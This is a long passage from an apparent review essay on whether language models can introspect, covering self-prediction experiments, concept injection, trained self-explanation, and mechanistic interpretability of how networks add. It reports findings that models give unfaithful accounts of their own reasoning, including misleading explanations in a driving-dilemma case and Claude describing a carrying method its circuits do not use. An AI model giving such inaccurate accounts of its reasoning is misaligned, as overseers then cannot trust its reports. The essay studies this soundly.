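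Binder and colleagues asked models about answers they hadn't given yet, such as what the second character of their response to a prompt would be. The models had to reply directly, without writing out the response or any reasoning. Before special training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

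To test whether a model uses inside information to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama itself had been trained on. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. They also changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions changed to match. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

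They suggest that the models may have simulated themselves. Asked whether its answer to 36 plus 59 would be odd or even, a model could compute 95 internally and then check whether 95 is odd. An outsider can't take this shortcut, so it would be privileged access, but only to the answer. The shopkeeper who adds in her head could also say in advance that her answer will be odd, and still be wrong about how she adds. (Even this ability was limited. The models, which are old now, failed to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories.)

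Using GPT-4o as the outsider is also a problem. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself best without any privileged access. Similarly, a woman who guesses what "people" would order in a restaurant may do best at predicting her own order, because her idea of what people like reflects her own tastes. A fairer test would use a near twin of the model as the outsider.

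Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used near twins. They tested 21 open models, without special training, on pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured a model's preference directly, by the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

*direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)*

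They also asked each model which sentence was better, and compared its answers with its own direct preferences and those of other models, some of which differed from it only in the random numbers that training started from. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own preferences better than those of a model that differs only in this way.

The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a similar test about predicting words. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's preferences, and being the same model added nothing. The models judged grammar well above chance by both methods, so confusion about the questions doesn't explain the result. But the two methods often disagreed about the same pair of sentences, so a model's stated judgements of grammar may draw on different knowledge from what it uses to write.

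This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and asked about different things. But it leaves a gap in their argument, because nobody knows whether a nearly identical model with the same training would have predicted Llama just as well. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did (*p* = 0.021), but most of the other models were not close relatives of the model they were predicting. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and the choice a model would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.

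A model may be able to report its internal activity accurately by using information that an outsider also has. In one kind of experiment, researchers divide sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Models do well at this, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers could do as well from the words of the sentences alone, before the network had processed them. When they used labels that still came from internal activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

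### How much an explanation helps an observer

Explanations are supposed to convey why a model does something, which is different from knowing what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in at most two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

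Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

*NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

Suppose the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them. The explanations remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is one third. It would be 1 if explanations made prediction perfect, 0 if they made no difference, and negative if they made prediction worse.

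All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

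Any sensible explanation might raise the score, so a positive score doesn't show that the model has privileged access. To test for such access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
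| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently more useful than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. The advantage is small, though, because explanations from a model that knew only the question and the answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of the rest may come from models having access to their own written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which don't reason in writing first, also had an advantage of 1.7 points. Because the substitute explanations always came from a different family of models, similarity rather than privileged access could explain the advantage here too. It would be interesting to see the same comparison with substitute explanations from very similar models.

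Claude's story about carrying the 1 would score well here too, since it would help a predictor that couldn't add.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether the model could report the change. He recorded the model's activity in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference roughly represents bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected "thought". The question was the same with or without the injection, so an observer who read only the question couldn't tell whether a pattern had been injected.

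Lindsey requires a self-report to be correct and to depend causally on the state it describes, not only through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation, without having registered the state first. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an injected thought, a question that a tendency to say "love" doesn't answer.

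With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary self-description, Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said that it was an accident. But when he added the pattern representing that word to Claude's internal activity from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intentional. This suggests that a model's account of what it did can draw on its earlier internal activity, not just the transcript. It also shows that the account can be wrong if someone tampers with that activity.

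In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections on average, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of its wrong guesses. If the model had partial information about the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

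The right answers also came later in the response than the wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it detected about as many injections, but at many layers it mentioned the injected concept less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is odd without identifying what it is, and that the correct names come from the injection itself, which pushes the model towards talking about that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice something real about their own minds and then make up the details.

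Even the models' ability to notice an injection is less specific than it looks. Under injection, Qwen agreed that it felt as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials at one setting, though it said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they did not alter the model's activity but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often called this an injection too. When the models could also choose manipulation through the prompt as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

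Neither group could test Claude Opus 4.1 in this way, since outsiders can't alter its internal activity. It may be better than the open models at identifying what has happened to it, but its 20 percent success rate doesn't show that, because the original test didn't require it to distinguish an injection from anything else unusual.

Locating an injection may also take very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a pattern into one of nine sentences and asked a model which one it was. Early in training, the model did no better than chance, although a simple classifier could read the answer from its internal activity 98.3 percent of the time. By the end, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, so it had learned to report something that was already easy to read from its activity. Rubin and colleagues point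 out that this ability need not extend to harder tasks, such as explaining the model's reasoning.

Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection takes privileged access, but they think introspection takes more. A model that judges a film review to be positive uses its internal activity, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. They would also require the model to represent its own states, which accurate reports alone can't establish. This is reasonable if the question is whether models are self-aware. An auditor who wants to know how a model reached an answer needs only a report that reliably changes when the process does. None of the injection experiments shows that a model's reports of the method it used meet this standard.

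### Teaching models to describe themselves

Perhaps models describe themselves badly because they have had no practice at it with correct answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models something new to describe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who is looking for a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, and chose the option with the higher total:

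*total = Σ (weight × value of the feature)*

Suppose Macbeth's weight for high ceilings is 80 and his weight for size is −40, and the two flats are equal on every other feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for size, so its total is 72 − 20 = 52. Flat B scores 0.4 and 0.1, so its total is 32 − 4 = 28, and Macbeth takes flat A. The models received 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

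The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations for the same models without the training were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

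Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best figure found for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. For new characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

This is better than predicting one's own answers, because the weights partly describe how the model decides. But it isn't a test of privileged access, because the untrained models hadn't seen the choices, and an outsider who had could estimate the weights with simple statistics, as the researchers did. For preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, another model might also guess well from common sense.

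Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations by other models. They used other tools to find facts about a model's internal workings, then trained two explainers, a copy of that model and a different model, to state those facts. In one task, the researchers replace some of the original model's activity as it completes "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer is trained to predict whether the answer changes, and to what. In another task, the explainer predicts how the original model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed.

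| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Effects of replacing activity: fully correct | Effects of removing a hint: fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The results for hints are encouraging, because Eftekharizadeh found that models almost never mention such influences unprompted. The results suggest that training can help a lot, especially when the explainer is a copy of the model it explains.

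However, being the same model may not matter in itself. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activity respond to. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. Two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that similarity between models mattered for grammar, with no added effect from being the same model. For the tasks in the table, Li and colleagues report no results for a close relative of Qwen, so we can't tell whether one would have done as well as the copy.

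### Testing whether a decision and a report share a cause

A comparison with outsiders can't reveal whether a report depends on the process it describes. Suppose training teaches a model to prefer quiet washing machines and, separately, to say that it prefers them. The report would be true, but it would stay the same if the preference changed. Plunkett and colleagues admit that this could explain their results. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an accurate report depends on something correlated with the signal it is supposed to describe rather than the signal itself. Training on cases where researchers had altered the signal made such reports less common.

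In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for the link between decision and report. They used the same kind of task as Plunkett and colleagues, with characters such as Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the decisions, not on reports.

The model learned to decide long before it learned to report. After 1,000 steps of training, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So the reports became accurate without any training on reporting. (This doesn't always happen. Smaller models in the same family learned to decide but never reported well, and two of them ended up with reports that tended to be the reverse of the truth.)

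Atkinson and colleagues think the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. They had trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer, and when they removed it layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model depended on layers about five or six places earlier than the first version did. Perhaps the part of the network that puts preferences into words can use only information available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its preferences badly did much better when the researchers restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

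They then tested whether the decision and the report had a common cause, in four steps:

1. They froze the version from step 1,000 and the version from step 3,000. To each they added a second small adapter and trained it on the decisions of one new character, using the same data for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both models decided well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately.
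2. They turned each new adapter up gradually from off to on, and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the decision. They did the same for the report.
3. They compared the two sets of scores within each model, using a measure that is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.
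4. Since these scores only estimate causes, they also intervened. They switched on just the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

In the models that reported their preferences accurately, layer 38 mattered most for both deciding and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for deciding, so their reports apparently drew on a layer that didn't hold the preference.

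This is the best evidence so far that a model's description of how it decides can depend on what makes it decide that way. But an average of 0.34 is far from 1, and the two groups overlap, so the test can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be right for the wrong reasons. All the accurate reporters were also built on the version with more training, so the comparison can't by itself separate accurate reporting from other effects of longer training. The choices depended on five weights and a sum, which is much simpler than most of what people want models to explain.

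### Knowledge gained or a skill added

These experiments bear on whether training can turn knowledge-how into knowledge-that or only adds a separate skill of describing. Li and colleagues' method clearly only adds the skill. The original model stays frozen, so its know-how is unaffected, and a copy learns to describe the original from answers that researchers found by other means. Similarly, a ball player who reads in a psychology journal how her gaze moves learns a fact about how she catches, but her ability to catch doesn't depend on knowing it.

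The model that Atkinson and colleagues trained doesn't fit either answer well. Nobody taught it to report, and it could presumably put preferences into words before the experiment began. Training let this existing skill use the information behind the model's decisions. After 1,000 steps, the information about Samsa's dislike of noise, for example, was useful for choosing washing machines and not much else, so it was more like tacit knowledge than belief. After 3,000 steps, at least some of the same information also helped the model say why it made its choices. It is fairly natural to describe this as the model coming to know that noise matters to Samsa.

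An anti-intellectualist will point out that the model was already choosing well when its reports were poor. If it knew how to choose for Samsa then, its know-how didn't consist in knowledge it could state. Intellectualists can reply, as Stanley does about the punch-drunk boxer, that a person may know a fact and be bad at putting it into words. The experiment doesn't refute this reply, but the boxer can at least demonstrate his method, while the early model could produce only its choices and a wrong list of weights.

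Researchers could learn more by changing a preference after a model has learned to report it. If the report also changes, without further training on reports, it isn't just a description the model learned separately. Binder and colleagues found a similar result when their model's predictions changed to match its new behaviour, but the model was predicting its answers rather than reporting preferences. Accurate reports of Samsa's weights after such a change would be stronger evidence, though even a perfect list of weights wouldn't explain how the network combines them to make a choice.

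## Algorithms recovered from inside networks

Researchers can learn how a model adds without asking it, by tracing the computation in the network and writing down the procedure they find. This approach is called mechanistic interpretability. Addition is one of the tasks they understand best, and they first studied it in networks far smaller than a language model.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. Beckmann and Queloz use a network like this one as their example of principled understanding.

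The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle. If 113 numbers are evenly spaced, 55 is at an angle of 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the angle of 13.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them as follows:

1. It represents each number *a* by *sin(wa)* and *cos(wa)*, where *w = 2πk/113*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers go around the circle.
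2. It computes the cosine and sine of the sum from the angle-addition identities:

   *cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

   *sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*

3. It gives every possible answer *c*, from 0 to 112, a score:

   *cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)*

4. It adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

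The score at each frequency *k* is *cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)*. For 55 + 71 and the answer 13, *a + b − c* is 113, so the score is *cos(2πk)*, which is 1 at every frequency. If the five frequencies count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 14 gets about −2.

One frequency wouldn't be enough to clearly separate the correct answer, 13, from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. But 21 scores −0.99 at frequency 35, and its total over all five frequencies is only about 1.4.

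The evidence that the network uses this method is very strong. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the real scores with this sum slightly improved the network's performance. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

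They also found that the circuit formed well before it showed in the network's answers. After memorising its training sums, the network needed about 10,000 passes through the data to do well on new ones. The circuit grew gradually during this time, but accuracy on new sums jumped only once training had removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network contained a good general method but still failed new sums, which means it did not yet have the skill by the definition used here.

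Other networks have learned much the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small network on problems such as "b = 17, b + 14", in which it sometimes had to look up a number before adding it. The same component did the adding with or without a lookup, and it got 99.94 percent of sums right when the researchers ran it alone. Davies's criteria for tacit knowledge require this kind of shared mechanism behind differently presented inputs.

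### The clock and the pizza

Networks that give the same answers can add in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method Nanda found the "clock" and describes a second method, the "pizza", in a network with a slightly different design.

The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, the network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

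This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different arrangements of the numbers. With one circle it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent.

Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because the pizza method's scores include an extra factor, *|cos(w(a−b)/2)|*, which makes the network less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The methods would have been much harder to tell apart from the final answers alone.

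The clock and the pizza may not be separate methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

This makes it hard to say which "way" of adding a system knows or uses. The two networks add in the same way at the more abstract level, but at the more detailed level "I add the angles" would be true of one and false of the other. A self-description can therefore be correct at one level of detail and wrong at another. The intellectualist formula refers only to "some way", which leaves open which level counts.

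### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody can yet write down a formula for everything a language model does when it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that behaves roughly like Claude 3.5 Haiku but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, respond to things like "a number ending in 6". The researchers drew a graph of how the features influenced each other on a single prompt, then tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

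For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths:

- In the rough-size path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5".

Together these give 95, because no other number ending in 5 is as close to 92. As long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit is enough to correct it, so this method can get the right answer without carrying.

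The researchers checked the graph by suppressing some of the features. When they suppressed those for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding 39 and 59. This doesn't show whether Claude used the two paths or the school method, because adding 39 and 59 in columns also gives 98. When they suppressed the 9, Claude answered 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

The better evidence is that the two paths were largely independent. Suppressing the last-digit features left the rough-size path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. If the model were using the school method, suppressing the last-digit features should also have disrupted the tens, which depend on the ones through the carry.

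The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also helps with many tasks in which the text has no plus sign. It was active when Claude predicted, in a table of astronomical measurements, that an observation of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active when Claude predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

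When asked, Claude described the school method, and part of that description is close to the truth. Claude seems to look up the sum of 6 and 9, or at least its last digit, much as people remember their addition tables. But the graph contains no carry and no separate sum of the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and to explain by different processes. They say the model has no "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They traced the computation that produced 95, but don't report tracing the one that produced the explanation. The correct part of Claude's explanation could have come from textbooks or from its own lookup feature, and we can't tell which from their experiment.

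The method also has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Anthropic says that understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words. The replacement model doesn't fully match Claude, and it copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, so the method could miss a carry that Claude computes.

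In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By layer 19 of 32, the classifiers could detect almost perfectly whether a sum involved a carry in the ones, tens or hundreds. This doesn't show that Llama uses carries to add, because the two numbers determine whether there is a carry, and a network that represents the numbers well might make the carry easy to read without ever using it. Dalton tried changing the carries in Olmo-3-7B but could not reliably change its answers to match.

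### Algorithms and bags of heuristics

Claude's two paths are rules of thumb that happen to work well together, and some researchers think language models do arithmetic entirely with such rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

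To find the parts of Llama that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran it on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted the component as important if this made the first problem's answer less likely and the second's more likely. The resulting circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic. Only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were needed in each of the later layers.

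Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One of them responds to subtraction problems whose answers are between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158, which fits this rule and several others, and the neurons that follow those rules each raise its score a little until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. Their standard was fairly lenient, because a neuron counted if its strongest responses overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems that the rule covers.

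The heuristics seem to have been the main source of correct answers from early in training, and they gradually became more like those in the finished model. In Nanda's small network, by contrast, a general method eventually replaced memorised answers.

A bag of heuristics isn't obviously different from an algorithm. One heuristic might narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, and another might fix the last digit. Together, they leave exactly one answer. If the model applies such rules reliably, it seems fair to call the result an algorithm, even though nobody would teach it.

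An algorithm for addition should work on unfamiliar cases, while a bag of heuristics will fail wherever it has no suitable rule. Yan cites earlier experiments in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped. These results favour heuristics, at least for those models. Yan concludes that Llama computes its answers rather than remembering them, which could be true whether it uses an algorithm or heuristics.

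### Six months after August

A 2026 study of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, found much more order among such neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They knew that the model represents the months in a circle, so it could have found the answer as Nanda's network would, by moving around a circle of 12. But the model does something else:

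1. It treats August as 8.
2. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14.
3. It converts 14 to February.

All this takes place in one forward pass. The second step happens mostly in layer 18, which the model also uses to add ordinary numbers, hours and days of the week.

The model does use circles to add, but they suit ordinary decimal numbers, not months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where much of the research took place, explains that each circle represents the remainder after division by a particular number. For 6 + 8, the model works out several small sums in parallel:

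| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on that circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

There are also circles of 50 and 100. The circles of 2, 5 and 10 are enough to determine that the answer ends in 4, and the larger ones distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. This looks a lot like the way Claude computes the last digit and the rough size separately, although the two groups of researchers used different methods on different models.

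The small circles seem to help the model tell neighbouring numbers apart. A circle of 100 could in principle represent every number the model needs here, but 14 and 15 are very close together on it and on opposite sides of the circle of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that deal with odd and even sums, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

The researchers' best evidence comes from moving activity between tasks. They took the activity that represents the sum in "6 + 8 =" and put it into questions about months. The model then tended to answer "February", whatever the question was, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also put activity from "six months after August" into ordinary addition problems. The model never answered these with a month, and in more than 60 percent of such tests it gave the expected sum, 14 in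 this case, or that sum plus 100. They suspect that the extra 100 appears because the model never needs to represent hundreds when it is working with months.

This method also shows where some mistakes come from. Llama often fails on questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" But when the researchers moved the activity from such questions into addition problems, the correct sum, 30, came out 63 percent of the time. So the model can often do the addition but then fail to turn the sum into a month.

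Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP, do most of the adding there. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. Each of the 28 belongs to a group that works on one of the circles. A neuron that responds to even sums would seem to be just another heuristic if examined alone. At least some of the heuristics in Nikankin's bag may therefore have been better organised than they looked.

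The steering experiment is less convincing. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's position on the circles directly, so that "four months after March" should give June instead of July. This worked, but they had to make the signal ten times its natural strength. A signal that strong might change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Goodfire acknowledges this in a footnote, calling the story "compelling, but incomplete". The experiments that moved activity between tasks don't have this problem, because they used activity from real prompts at its natural strength.

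Feucht and colleagues don't know how Llama turns 14 into February, and they don't claim that other models work the same way. Llama correctly answers 82 percent of questions about months when the interval is a year or less, but it can't do the same kind of arithmetic when asked explicitly for a sum modulo 12.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms perfectly passed even the sort of test that Feucht and colleagues relied on, which checks whether changing a network's internal activity has the effects that an algorithm predicts.

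Something similar happens in large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits that each explained how a language model did the same task. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable.

The same paper found that two standard ways of disabling neurons gave completely different results for which neurons mattered. One method sets a neuron's activity to zero, and the other replaces it with activity from some other input. Zero may be a value the neuron hardly ever takes, so the first method can cause damage that has little to do with the neuron's normal function. Feucht and colleagues set neurons to zero when they measured the drop from 95 to 24 percent, which might have been smaller with the other method. The experiments that moved sums between tasks don't depend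 on this choice.

There are ways to describe a mechanism besides circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states.

Davies looked to causes to answer Quine's puzzle about which rules a speaker follows. These results make that answer less satisfying, because several accounts of the causes may fit equally well.

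Some accounts of a network's algorithm can still be ruled out. The formula for Nanda's network predicts its scores for every possible sum, and an account that left out the five frequencies would be wrong. Zhong and colleagues also ruled out the clock algorithm for their pizza network. The case against Claude using the school method is good but weaker, because it depends on a partial trace and a handful of interventions. Researchers could strengthen it by showing that no equally good account of the same activity includes a carry. Failing to find such an account wouldn't be enough, because the tools capture little of the computation and could miss a carry.

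### What would show that an explanation uses the method

Even a perfect account of how Claude adds wouldn't show whether Claude's explanation of how it adds draws on the same computation. Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard of evidence for claims of this kind, starting from the observation that information can be present in a network without being important, and that changing it can have an effect even if the network doesn't normally use it.

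Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence that an explanation uses some piece of information. Each has an innocent explanation, and each needs its own control:

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for writing any text | Try other components that are about as important in general |
| Moving activity from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Move activity that carries different information |
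| A pattern in the activity reveals the information, and changing it has an effect | The information is there but unused | Find a pattern in the same way from scrambled labels, and change that instead |

In the experiment where a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random pattern of similar shape, which many researchers would have accepted as proof. But in the last control, changing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect.

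The standard is deliberately asymmetric. If a result fails its control, the link between the answer and the explanation has not been established, but it could still exist in a part of the network that the experiment didn't reach. Passing isn't conclusive either. In the one case that passed, the real change and the control change differed in size.

Nobody has applied a test like this to Claude's account of carrying the 1. Researchers could keep 95 in the transcript but replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 in Claude's earlier activity. If Claude then said that it had added 9 and 9, its explanation would seem to draw on the lookup. If it still said "6 + 9 = 15", it might just be reading the question. The researchers would also have to try replacing the feature with an irrelevant one, in case any disturbance of that size had a similar effect.

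### Whose knowledge it is

When Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, they gained knowledge-that. They can state the method, defend it and teach it to others. The network didn't change, so if it knows how to add, it already knew before anyone looked inside. It couldn't have stated the method, because it can only output numbers from 0 to 112.

Knowing the network's algorithm doesn't make researchers any better at adding. To add 55 and 71 modulo 113, a person would do much better to subtract 113 from 126 than to compare 113 sums of cosines. The researchers know that the network's method is a way to add, and could carry it out slowly with a calculator, but they don't have the network's skill.

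If Claude 3.5 Haiku read the research on its two paths, it could probably describe them correctly. But it would have learned about them from an outside source, like the ball player who reads in a journal how her gaze moves, and would presumably perform as before.

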